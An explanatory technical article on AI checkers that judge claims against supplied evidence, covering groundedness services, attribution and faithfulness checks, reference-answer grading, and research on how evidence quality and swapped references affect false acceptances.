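# AI checkers whose verdicts depend on the evidence they are given

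## What it means to check a claim against supplied evidence

An evidence-based checker is a program, nowadays usually a language model, that takes a statement and some documents and returns a verdict on whether the documents support the statement. Companies use these checkers to catch chatbots' invented answers before customers read them. Researchers use them to score summaries and citations, and AI developers use them to grade models in training. In these systems, the checker judges the statement only against the documents it is given and does not look for other evidence.

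The checker can be written as a function V(claim, evidence) that returns a verdict. The claim is a statement, or one atomic part of a longer answer. The evidence is the material the checker is given to judge the claim against, such as documents, retrieved passages, a reference answer, tool output or logs. The verdict can be a label such as "supported" or "refuted", or a score between 0 and 1. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) similarly writes the judging step of a fact-checking system as J(c, E), where c is the claim and E is a packet of at most eight passages that a search step has picked.

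The state of the world is not among the inputs. Take two situations, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, and suppose that the same documents arrive in both. A checker that goes strictly by its evidence must return the same verdict twice, and one of the two verdicts will mislead. (A language model also brings its parametric knowledge, the things it learned in training, and some of that can leak into the verdict. Designers often instruct the model to leave it aside.)

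### The four roles

An insurer's chatbot drafts the sentence "Your policy covers flood damage." The insurer's software sends the sentence to a checker, along with a few passages from the policy documents. The checker returns "supported", and the customer sees the sentence with a tick beside it. The chatbot is the writer of the claim, and the software is the caller, which invokes the checker and supplies the evidence. The customer is the relying party, who acts on the verdict without having seen the passages. If the software took the passages from last year's policy, V(claim, evidence) will not reveal the error.

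Computer security has a similar division of labour. In remote attestation, one machine gives another evidence that it is in a good state. *RFC 9334* divides the procedure among three roles: the attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party decides what to do with the result.

One system often plays several of the roles. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers. A single language model writes the answers, picks the pages to cite, and then audits each answer against those pages, so it is writer, caller and checker at once. Combining writer and caller affects the verdict's value most, because whoever made the claim then also chooses the evidence used to check it.

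A designer can take away some of the caller's control over the evidence. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), each claim comes with a locator, an address inside the original source, and the verifier itself fetches the passage from that address. This prevents the caller from misquoting the source, but the caller can still point to the wrong source or to an appropriate one that leaves something out.

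### Four questions under one label

A tick or the word "verified" could answer any of these:

1. Support: does the evidence back the claim?
2. Authenticity: does the evidence come from where it purports to come from, unaltered?
3. Accuracy and completeness: is the content of the evidence right, and is nothing missing that would change the picture?
4. Truth: is the claim true?

V(claim, evidence) checks whether the evidence supports the claim. A claim that passes is *grounded*, or supported, whether or not it is true. Evidence is *sound* if it is authentic, accurate and complete enough to settle the claim. If sound evidence supports a claim, the claim is true, but something other than the checker has to ensure that the evidence is sound.

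Suppose the evidence is a tourist brochure that gives the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened as 1923, a misprint for 1932. The claim "The bridge opened in 1923" is false, but it is grounded because it matches the brochure. A careful checker will reject "The bridge opened in 1932" as ungrounded, even though it is true. A digital signature from the tourist board would not help, because it would only confirm that the brochure is authentic, which it is.

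Financial auditors, who also work from papers supplied by an interested party (the company, which corresponds to an AI checker's caller), treat these questions separately. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets their rules. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, auditors are not expected to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do more if they see signs of tampering. For information the company produced, they must test accuracy and completeness, or test the controls meant to ensure them. For fiscal years from 15 December 2025, an amendment described in PCAOB's *Release No. 2025-004* (2025) extends the duty to outside information that the company passes on in electronic form. Auditors must find out where that information came from and how the company handled it.

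AI evaluation does not always separate support from truth cleanly. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) defines a SUPPORT verdict as one where the evidence, "taken at face value", suffices to conclude that the claim is true or very likely true. Only the phrase "taken at face value" distinguishes support from truth in that definition. Microsoft lists groundedness and correctness as separate measures in its guidance for developers, and notes that a developer may rightly prefer grounded answers to correct ones when the source material is deliberately false. But its example of a grounded falsehood is poor. A response credits Einstein with developing quantum mechanics, based on a text that mentions Einstein and quantum mechanics separately. That text does not support the claim, so a strict checker would reject the claim.

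The benchmark in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) classifies each claim about a neighbourhood by both its source (the supplied brief or outside knowledge) and its correctness. A true claim that is absent from the brief gets its own category, "recall". But the benchmark still treats the brief as correct when it conflicts with the facts, so a model's true claim would count as a hallucination if it contradicted an error in the brief.

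Grounding had almost no measured relation to accuracy in a study of online health answers. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google and examined the AI Overviews, the machine-written answers that appear above the search results. A classifier judged whether the cited pages supported each statement, and a language model graded each Overview against criteria written by physicians. The rank correlation between grounding and the score for accuracy and completeness was .01, as it was for accuracy alone. Overviews with no citations did about as well as those with them (40.4% of the available points against 39.2%). The classifier agreed with human coders on only 81% of a test sample, and such errors pull a correlation towards zero, so the real relation may be somewhat stronger. On shorter questions the correlation was .06, which still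 seems too weak to be useful to a reader.

Chauhan found much the same on a far smaller scale. Of the 25 multiple-choice answers that the audit labelled supported, 22 were correct, as were 15 of the 16 it labelled unsupported. Withholding every unsupported answer would therefore have discarded 15 correct answers to stop one wrong one. The model had presumably seen many of the papers in training. The samples are tiny, and among free-form answers, the supported ones were correct somewhat more often than the unsupported ones (8 of 14 against 5 of 12).

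An answer can look well grounded even when it relies on unreliable sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) therefore reports a "credible groundedness" score alongside the ordinary groundedness score. The two scores differed for all four assistants in the study.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges AI agents carrying out tasks on a computer, with labels that distinguish between two kinds of evidence. An agent's log of its own actions is "record" evidence, and a check on the files it left behind is "world" evidence. An outcome that rests on the log alone is labelled UNVERIFIED, however well the log supports it. SUPPORTED means that every check passed, including at least one on the files, but some of the evidence was limited. VERIFIED requires conclusive evidence. On 36 tasks with both good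 and bad attempts to choose from, the system picked a good one in 30, compared with 24 for a method that had the same model score the transcripts. The two methods differ in more than their evidence, so the improvement cannot be attributed to file inspection alone.

### Three forms of the same function

Researchers have built V(claim, evidence) under several names. An *attribution check* takes a claim and the source it cites. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gave the test its standard form, in which a statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to P, s". The hearer may do some reasoning. For example, if a page gives George Harrison's birth date and the release date of his first solo album, the hearer can affirm that, according to the page, he was 25 when the album came out. Rashkin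 and colleagues expressly avoid judging whether the statement is factual. They assume that the source is a reference and leave its quality to other measures.

In *SEVA* (2026), the request to the checker contains a claim, a source and the question of whether the claim is attributable to the source. In one worked example, the claim gives the number of countries in a study as 12, and the source gives it as 8. The checker marks the mismatch and proposes changing 12 to 8. This correction makes the claim attributable to the source, but it is correct about the study only if the source is, which the checker had no means to test.

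A *faithfulness check* tests a summary against the document it was supposed to summarise. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the checker receives that document and a single sentence of the summary. The sentence passes only if the document directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. This is arguably all the checker needs to test, since a faithful summary of a mistaken article should contain the mistakes. *Orbit AI* (2026) applies the term beyond summaries, in evaluating systems that answer questions from company documents. It calls an answer faithful if the evidence available to the model supports it, and correct if it contains the expected benchmark answer.

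The last form, *grading against a reference answer*, uses that expected answer as the evidence. It is a single stored text, and the checker compares a model's output with it. OpenAI's *Graders* documents an interface of this kind, which the company is now retiring. The grader receives a field named `reference_answer` and the model's output, and returns a number from 0 to 1. The guide also calls the reference the "ground truth", but the field accepts any string, correct or not. Gaps in a reference mostly cause the checker to fail good answers rather than pass bad ones. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading against references wrongly passed 5 of 624 answers and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references were incomplete.

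### A commercial example: Google's check-grounding service

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a checker that any developer can call. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents that a search step has fetched.) The caller sends an "answer candidate" of up to 4,096 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and a list of up to 200 "facts", each a text of at most 10,000 characters. The caller may label a fact with, for example, its author or title, and may set a threshold for citations. The service is meant to answer within half a second, so that a chatbot can use it on every reply.

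Google Cloud's service returns a support score from 0 to 1, with citations to the facts that support each sentence. The score loosely approximates the fraction of claims in the answer that the facts support, not the probability that the answer is true. Each sentence counts as one claim, and a sentence that is only partly right gets no credit. Google Cloud's example supplies two short texts about the film *Titanic* and tests the answer "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". The answer scores 0.54 because the texts support only the first of its two sentences. If a "fact" that gave Brad Pitt the lead were added, the second sentence would also count as supported under the guide's rules.

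Google Cloud's *Method*, the technical reference for the interface, lists every field of the request and the response, and none of them records a test of whether a supplied "fact" is authentic, accurate or complete. The author labels are also unchecked. Given the text "Toronto is the capital of Ontario" with "Wikipedia" as the author label, the service counts the claim "Wikipedia cites that Toronto is the capital of Ontario" as grounded, though no one has looked at Wikipedia. The claim that the Government of Ontario says so would score lower, even though it is very likely true. In the guide, the same passage about *Titanic* is labelled "Simple Wikipedia" in the sample code and "Rotten Tomatoes" in the list of example facts. The interface would accept either label, though at most one can be right.

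The service does what its technical description promises, so none of this is a defect. The same guide's looser statement to developers, that the score indicates the "overall accuracy" of a response, is more worrying. Amazon offers a service of the same design, which AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes as checking whether a response is "factually accurate based on the source". The words "based on the source" limit the claim to the supplied evidence, but a relying party who sees only a tick can easily miss that limit.

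### How often a false claim gets through

A *false acceptance* is a verdict of "supported" or "correct" on a claim that is false. Its rate depends on the checker's reading and on the evidence that callers supply, and a short formula keeps these apart. Take only the false claims that reach the checker. Let s be the share of them that arrive with sound evidence. Let a be the rate at which the checker accepts false claims when the evidence is sound, and b the rate at which it accepts them when the evidence is unsound. Then

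false acceptance = s·a + (1 − s)·b

Suppose nine in ten false claims come with sound evidence (s = 0.9), and the checker wrongly accepts 5% of those (a = 0.05) and 95% of the rest (b = 0.95). It then accepts 14% of all false claims (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14). About two thirds of these errors come from the one in ten claims with bad evidence.

A perfect reader would accept exactly what its evidence supports. If the unsound evidence does support the false claims, replacing the checker with a perfect reader lowers a to 0 but raises b slightly, to 1, and the new checker still accepts 10% of false claims. Keeping the original checker and raising s from 0.9 to 0.99 would lower the rate to about 6%.

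The value of b depends on what is wrong with the evidence. A forged document that states the false claim outright should push b towards 1 for any competent checker. If the decisive page is missing and the remaining pages don't address the claim, a careful checker will not accept it, and b can be low.

It is also easy to overestimate s, because it is the share of false claims, not of all claims, that come with sound evidence. Suppose that out of 1,000 claims, 50 are false and 20 come with unsound evidence, so the evidence is sound for 98% of claims. Unsound evidence tends to accompany false claims, since a writer who works from a wrong document will write wrong things. If all 20 claims with unsound evidence are false, s is 30 out of 50, or 0.6, and with the same a and b as before, the checker accepts 41% of the false claims.

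A benchmark that supplies only sound evidence can measure a, but not b or s. Pavlíček and colleagues come close to separating the two sources of error by experiment. They ran 293 claims through one system twice, first with small stores of passages picked out by human annotators, then with the full collections, which for the Wikipedia claims meant some twenty million passages. With the small stores, the complete evidence nearly always reached the judge (for 226 of the 228 claims that had any), so the remaining mistakes arose after the search. With the full collections, and the same model and budgets, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Accuracy also counts needless abstentions as errors, so these figures are not estimates of a and b. They also come from one fairly small model and from claims that the researchers had used while developing the system. Among the Wikipedia claims, the loss was in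 those whose correct label was "not enough information", perhaps because such a large store nearly always contains something that looks relevant.

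## How a checker turns documents into a verdict

Most checkers compute V(claim, evidence) in steps. They split the answer into claims, match each claim to passages, judge whether the passages support it, and combine the judgements into a score, which a threshold turns into a verdict. Three papers shaped this method. Rashkin and colleagues supplied the test of support, which is whether one can say "According to P, s" of a passage P and a statement s. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split long answers into single facts and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. *MiniCheck* (2024) then showed that a small model, with 770 million parameters, could judge support about as well as GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost.

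### Splitting and matching

Min and colleagues define an atomic fact as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. The biographies that ChatGPT wrote for them in 2023 averaged 4.4 such facts per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A checker that gives a mixed sentence a single verdict either accepts the unsupported facts or rejects the supported ones.

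*MiniCheck* gives an example from a broadcast interview. A machine-written summary says that some airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control, and that experts disagree. The summary contains four atomic facts, two about the airlines and two about the experts. In the interview, the expert accepts the airlines' point about weather but rejects the one about labour, so the interview supports three of the four facts but not the one that experts disagree about weather.

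A language model usually splits the answer into claims, and does it fairly well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors read 410 machine-split claims and found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026) reports splitting problems in 11 of 120 text segments from answers to veterinary questions, mostly minor ones that barely changed the scores. Failing to split a statement looks more harmful. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) repeatedly found statements with several parts that were left whole and passed even though the evidence supported only some of the parts.

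The checker then selects passages for each claim, because a store can hold millions and the judging model can read only a few. Pavlíček and colleagues' system ranks passages once by shared words and once by similarity of meaning, then merges the two rankings and keeps 40 candidates. Another model reorders these, and the system gives at most eight to the judging model. When the system searched about 20 million Wikipedia passages, the judging model received the complete evidence for 109 of the 128 claims that had any. The merged ranking found the evidence for 25 claims where ranking by shared words alone missed it.

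Splitting a claim into sub-claims seems to help only if each sub-claim is given its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) divided 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims and had people mark the sentences relevant to each one. A model judged the rumours better when each sub-claim came with its own sentences. When every sub-claim came with the same block of evidence, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse. Mistakes on sub-claims also carried over into the final verdict, and a confident wrong label did more damage than an abstention.

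This probably explains why other researchers have found splitting unnecessary. *MiniCheck* matched GPT-4 without splitting, but it, too, checks every part of a sentence against the same document. Splitting is still useful in such cases because a score that gives partial credit has to count separate parts.

### Judging support

Developers use three kinds of judge. An *entailment classifier* takes two texts and labels the second as implied by the first, contradicted by it, or neither. The small trained checkers were developed from these classifiers but train on data closer to the errors that language models make. To create training data for one of them, *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that establish a fact only when read together, then wrote a document around each pair. Removing one sentence of a pair produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported a claim containing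 that fact. A model that trains on both versions has to learn to check every part of a claim. MiniCheck returns only "supported" or "unsupported", so it returns "unsupported" whether a document contradicts a claim or never mentions it.

The third kind is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. It costs more to run but can return more than a label. The judge in Pavlíček and colleagues' system, for example, also returns its assessment of each passage, its confidence and a written justification.

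Some systems skip the judging and measure resemblance. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores a claim c, made in answer to a question x, as

R(c) = max over documents d of [sim(x, d) · sim(c, d)]₊

where sim is the similarity of two texts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and the subscript turns negative values into zero. This is cheap, but resemblance is not support. "The excess is £250" and "The excess is £500" are very similar sentences.

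### One answer, worked through to its score

The insurer's chatbot now drafts a longer reply: "Your policy covers flood damage up to £50,000. The excess is £250, and you must report damage within 30 days." (The excess is the part of a loss that the customer pays.) The software supplies three passages from the policy:

- P1: "We will pay up to £50,000 for damage caused by flood."
- P2: "The excess is £500 for flood claims and £250 for all other claims."
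- P3: "You must tell us about any damage within 30 days."

The splitter produces three claims, and the judge scores each against each passage. The numbers here are invented but typical.

| Claim | P1 | P2 | P3 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy covers flood damage up to £50,000 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| The excess for flood damage is £250 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| The customer must report flood damage within 30 days | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

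*MiniCheck* takes the highest score for each claim and calls the claim supported if that score exceeds 0.5. The first and third claims pass and the second fails. Min and colleagues' score is the fraction of claims that are supported, here 2/3, or 0.67.

That figure depends heavily on choices that the customer never sees. With a threshold of 0.9, only the first claim passes and the score is 0.33. If each sentence counts as one claim, as in Google's service, the second sentence gets no credit and the score is 0.5. A rule that every claim must pass rejects the whole answer. The score also depends on the splitter, which added the words "for flood damage" to the second claim. Without them, the claim would read "The excess is £250", which P2 could well appear to support, and the score would then be 1.

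Developers can set the threshold from data instead of picking a round number. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses a statistical method to choose a threshold from labelled claims that keeps errors on similar new answers below a chosen rate. The labels come from a language model that sees the retrieved evidence and a reference answer, so the guarantee can be no better than that model's verdicts.

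Taking the best single passage also fails when the support is spread over several. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. One passage says that Mira founded Acme, another that she was born in Alder, and another that Alder is in France. None of them supports the claim alone. The obvious remedy is to show the judge all the passages together, which makes its inputs longer. Checking each fact against each document separately also takes considerable computation. *MiniCheck* counts between 130 and 205 checks for a biography of 110 to 150 words if each fact is checked against five documents.

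### How accurate the judges are

A small trained checker can now match a large general model on the standard tests. Si, Wang and colleagues (*FaithLens*, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 28,000 examples written by a larger model. They discarded examples with wrong labels, and explanations that did not make the right label easier to predict. They then rewarded the model for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a weaker, untrained model to the correct verdict.

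FaithLens was tested on 12 datasets, which cover summaries, answers from retrieved documents and claims that require several steps of reasoning. Scores are in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims and has a maximum of 100. FaithLens averaged 86.4, GPT-5.2 86.1, a later 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck 80.7, and AlignScore, an older and much smaller classifier, 75.6. The lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, but 1,200 checks cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. Splitting the claims first raised FaithLens's score only to 86.6 and slightly lowered GPT-5.2's.

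Such tests help estimate a, the error rate with sound evidence in the earlier formula, but they probably understate even that rate. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), language models flagged examples in these benchmarks that might have bad labels, and people reviewed them. Si and colleagues, who used the cleaned version of the benchmarks, report that 9.1% of the examples turned out to be ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. The cleaned version corrects the mislabelled examples and leaves out the ambiguous ones, though a checker in use has to give a verdict on those too.

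### Why the correct label is often in dispute

Many ambiguous cases depend on how much outside knowledge a judge may use. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) give an example from golf in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. An article says that Jack Nicklaus first put on a green jacket in 1963, at a younger age than anyone before him, and that he had six by 1986. A summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. The article doesn't mention the Masters, so a judge will call the summary faithful only if they know, as golf fans do, that the winner receives a green jacket.

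Rashkin and colleagues' test relies on what an ordinary hearer would affirm. Ding and colleagues object that real annotators differ in background and expertise, so they add a category, *Out-Dependent*, for sentences that the document implies only when combined with outside knowledge. In their benchmark, VeriGray, two annotators labelled 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries and had to cite a web page whenever they used this label. About 74% of the sentences were faithful, 15% unfaithful and 9% Out-Dependent. In GPT-5's summaries, about 6% of the sentences were unfaithful.

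A benchmark that forces the 9% into "supported" or "unsupported" partly measures whether a checker has the same general knowledge as the annotators. A strict checker will reject true sentences such as the one about Nicklaus, while a lenient one uses parametric knowledge for a verdict that should rest on the documents. The models that Ding and colleagues tested mostly erred on the lenient side, labelling Out-Dependent sentences as faithful.

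VeriGray is also hard when the disputed sentences are removed and only those with clear labels remain. On these, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, or 83.6% with access to the web pages the annotators had saved. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful sentences, so guessing scores 50%. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter model reached only 60.8% and caught about a quarter of the unfaithful sentences. Its respectable score in Si and colleagues' tests clearly does not carry over to every kind of text. A company that wants to use a small checker should test it on its own documents first.

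### A score that rewards saying little

If the insurer's chatbot drops the wrong claim about the excess, its score rises from 0.67 to 1. The customer is no longer misinformed about the excess, but still hasn't been told what it is. The score measures *precision*, the share of the claims made that have support, but not *coverage* (or recall), the share of the relevant facts that the answer states. Min and colleagues pointed this out and left coverage for later work. Measuring it requires a list of the facts that a good answer should contain, and for most questions no such list exists.

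Formula 1 racing is an exception, because public timing data records every pit stop, tyre change and position. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, used this data to list the checkable facts behind each strategic decision, and had language models explain the decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 was the most precise of six models (0.89), but it covered only 0.46 of the facts. It came last on the F1 score, which is high only if precision and coverage are both high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, with a precision of 0.82 and a coverage of 0.84.

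The reversal is this stark only in Portuguese. In English, grok-4.3 covered 0.84 of the facts and had the best F1, although a content filter had removed about a third of its English cases. In all three languages, the most precise model did not have the best F1. Santillana found a milder form of the same disagreement between precision and F1 in weather forecasts, where each record has only a few facts to leave out.

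When Santillana told five models to state every fact the data supported, their average coverage in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47. This result is strange, so caution seems right until someone repeats it. Santillana also reports that failures in the claim-extraction step can count as zero coverage, and that they reversed one ranking until a re-run corrected it.

The precision score also leaves out any claim the splitter doesn't pick out. Santillana's extractor recognises only a fixed list of fact types. One model named a driver and described a title fight, neither of which was in its data, but still got a perfect score because neither detail was of a listed type.

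### Errors of reading and gaps in the evidence

A wrong verdict can mean that the judge misread the evidence or that it never received it. In their two runs, with small preselected stores and with the full collections, Pavlíček and colleagues traced the annotated evidence for each claim from the store to the judge. These are the errors their basic one-search system made on claims for which annotators had recorded evidence:

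| Where the evidence was lost | Preselected stores | Full stores |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| In the store, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but dropped before judging | 2 | 3 |
| Software failure | 4 | 2 |
| Nowhere: the judge had it all | 56 | 20 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

Evidence was missing in 2 of the 62 errors with the preselected stores and 68 of the 90 with the full ones. For the real-world claims in the sample, the preselected stores held the annotators' own short answers, whereas the full stores held web pages. The researchers counted evidence from those pages as complete if some passage from every cited page reached the judge, even if it wasn't the relevant passage. Because of this difference in the measure, the drop from 56 to 20 does not show that the judge read better with the full stores. On the Wikipedia claims, where the measure stayed the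 same, the total was 27 errors in both conditions.

The table leaves out the 65 Wikipedia claims whose correct label was "not enough information". The system got 16 of these wrong with preselected stores and 51 wrong with the full store. Of those 51 errors, 48 were a definite "supported" or "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages justified any of those 48 verdicts, so some of the errors may be due to doubtful labels.

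More searching did not make up for the losses. An agent that chose its own searches made about eight to eleven model calls per claim, compared with roughly one for the basic system. On 714 fresh Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points lower than the basic system, a difference well within the margin of error.

Some errors with complete evidence were abstentions rather than misreadings. In 33 cases with preselected stores, the system answered "not enough information" although the judge had all the evidence it needed. The judge abstained in 15 of them. In one, the evidence described a film as science fiction, but the judge did not count that as refuting the claim that it was a horror film. In the other 18, the judge gave a definite verdict, but an automatic rule overrode it. One such rule looked for words like "said" or "announced" and then required evidence of who had said what. It treated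 "states" as a verb in a claim about revenue that "goes to states". Seven of the ten verdicts this rule blocked were correct.

Rules of this kind exist to stop unsupported verdicts, and some were useful. One caught replies in which the judge's reasoning concluded "refuted" but its verdict field contained "supported". The rule could only change such a verdict to "not enough information", even though the reasoning had already reached the right answer. Fixing these rules would take much less work than building a better search.

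### More roles or larger models

A developer can use more computation to judge the same evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this on 300 real-world claims: a larger judge, a vote among five readings by the same judge with the passages reordered, and a "Tribunal". For each claim, every method received the same packet, which mixed the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims. In the Tribunal, two roles propose quotations for and against the claim, a program checks that the quotations exist, and an auditor judges each one without knowing which side it was meant to help. The program then derives a verdict from the quotations that pass both checks, or abstains.

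| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One judge, 9 billion parameters | 186 |
| One judge, 27 billion parameters, same family | 156 |
| Five votes by the 9-billion judge | 196 |
| Tribunal alone, six versions | 153–164 |
| 9-billion judge, overruled when its Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 |

The larger judge did worse because it answered "not enough information" more often, for 151 claims against the smaller judge's 93. When it did reach a decision, it was right slightly more often (81% against 75%). One claim named two men who had been jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but not the names, so the larger judge answered "not enough information", while the smaller one accepted the claim. The annotators had also accepted it, so the larger judge's answer counted as an error. The result may not hold for larger judges in general,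 since the researchers had developed the prompt on the smaller model, compressed all the models and switched off their step-by-step reasoning.

The vote and the combination of judge and Tribunal brought similar small gains, and each processed about five times as much text as a single reading. Unlike the vote, the Tribunal leaves a record of quotations that a person can inspect. The Tribunal's results depended mainly on the auditor, and using an auditor from another developer did not make its errors more independent. Working alone as judges, the 27-billion model and a model from Google's Gemma family were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

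Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the annotated evidence and left only the passages written for other claims. The smaller judge still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the larger on 21. Most of these verdicts were correct, either because one of the remaining passages happened to be relevant or because the model could answer without the evidence. Only 11 of the smaller judge's 43 verdicts were "supported", so missing evidence alone led to few false acceptances here.

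The Tribunal's requirement of a genuine quotation did not always keep out irrelevant evidence. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One of the unrelated passages identified a prank website called React 365 as the source of a different story. Both proposing roles quoted this passage, and the program confirmed that the quotation was real. The smaller auditor then accepted it as evidence about the vegan claim, and the Tribunal returned "refuted".

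## When the evidence contradicts what the checker already knows

Suppose a checker learned in training that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, but is given a tourist brochure that misprints the year as 1923. If it follows the brochure, it will accept the false claim that the bridge opened in 1923. If it relies on its training instead, it will reject that claim, but it will no longer be doing the task the caller set.

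Overriding the evidence looks better here only because the reader knows that the brochure is wrong. A conflict alone does not show which side is mistaken. If a newspaper names a prime minister who took office this morning, a checker that relies on its training will reject the right name. Training is also a poor source for local facts, such as one insurer's excess, and companies often supply documents for those facts. Removing the evidence doesn't help either. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* notes that judges without a reference answer tend to overrate wrong answers.

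### The swapped-reference experiment

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, measured how far language models follow a reference answer that they take to be wrong. They drew 1,000 questions each from NaturalQuestions-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds).

For each question, the researchers kept the original reference answer and created a wrong one. For example, they replaced Shere Khan with Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o then wrote one answer to match each reference, which gave four pairs of reference and answer. The judge should mark an answer "correct" whenever it matches the reference it is paired with. If the reference is Bing Russell, the judge should mark "Bing Russell" as "correct" and "Shere Khan" as "incorrect".

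Thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families graded the pairs. Lee and colleagues scored each judge by its *reference-polarity accuracy gap*:

gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

Accuracy here is the share of verdicts that agree with the reference supplied, so a judge that goes strictly by the reference has a gap of zero. The researchers made the wrong references in two main ways. A *random swap* took another answer of the same type from the same collection, which often produced something absurd. For a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as "glaciers" for "volcanoes" in a question about what makes up Iceland. These are the gaps for four of the judges under random swaps, in percentage points:

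| Judge | NaturalQuestions-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

Plausible swaps produced smaller gaps, between 8 and 22 points for GPT-4o and at most 1.3 for GPT-5. Lee and colleagues describe the drops as substantial for every judge, but that description does not fit GPT-5. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B, which reasons at length before it answers, also did far better than the ordinary version.

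The results suggest that judges disregard a reference when it conflicts with their firm knowledge. The gap nearly vanished when the researchers used a judge's own mistaken answer as the wrong reference, so the large gaps do not come from an inability to compare two answers. The gap was also wider when the swapped-in person was famous than when the person was obscure, and it was narrower for questions about fast-changing facts.

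Changing the prompt did not solve the problem for GPT-4o. Telling it to rely solely on the reference cut the SciQ gap under random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but giving it worked examples left the gap at 49.2. Asking it to reason step by step narrowed the gap on all four collections under plausible swaps, but widened it on three of the four under random swaps, reaching 66.2 points on SciQ. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which this reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and found that the model appealed to its own knowledge in all of them. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the reference was wrong and that the answer repeated the error, then marked the answer "incorrect".

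Written reasoning hurt GPT-4o under random swaps, yet the thinking Qwen model did very well. Perhaps the thinking model kept to the reference more because of its training than because of its written steps. Size alone did not predict the result. On NaturalQuestions-Open with random swaps, the Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters had gaps of 23.7, 30.4 and 24.2 points.

### Adherence to the evidence and dependence on the caller

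By Lee and colleagues' standard, GPT-5 is a nearly perfect judge. A relying party who wants to know whether an answer is true could reasonably see it differently, because passing an answer that matches a wrong reference is a false acceptance. The paper's accuracy figures for each pair show how often the judges marked answers "correct" when the reference was wrong. These are the percentages for SciQ with random swaps:

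| Judge | False answer that matches the reference | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 94.4 | 25.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 92.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 14.5 |

GPT-5 accepted nearly every false answer that had a matching false reference, so its value of b in the earlier formula, the false-acceptance rate with unsound evidence, is close to 1. Whoever chooses the reference therefore largely determines the verdict. The same behavior makes GPT-5 a reliable grader when the references are good, even for facts it never learned.

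GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the false answers, but it also rejected about 85% of the true ones. It seems to have accepted an answer only when it agreed with both the reference and the model's own knowledge. Such a judge blocks many false answers when the reference is corrupted, but its verdicts don't show the relying party which answer is true. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to independent judgement, though it still accepted nearly half of the false answers.

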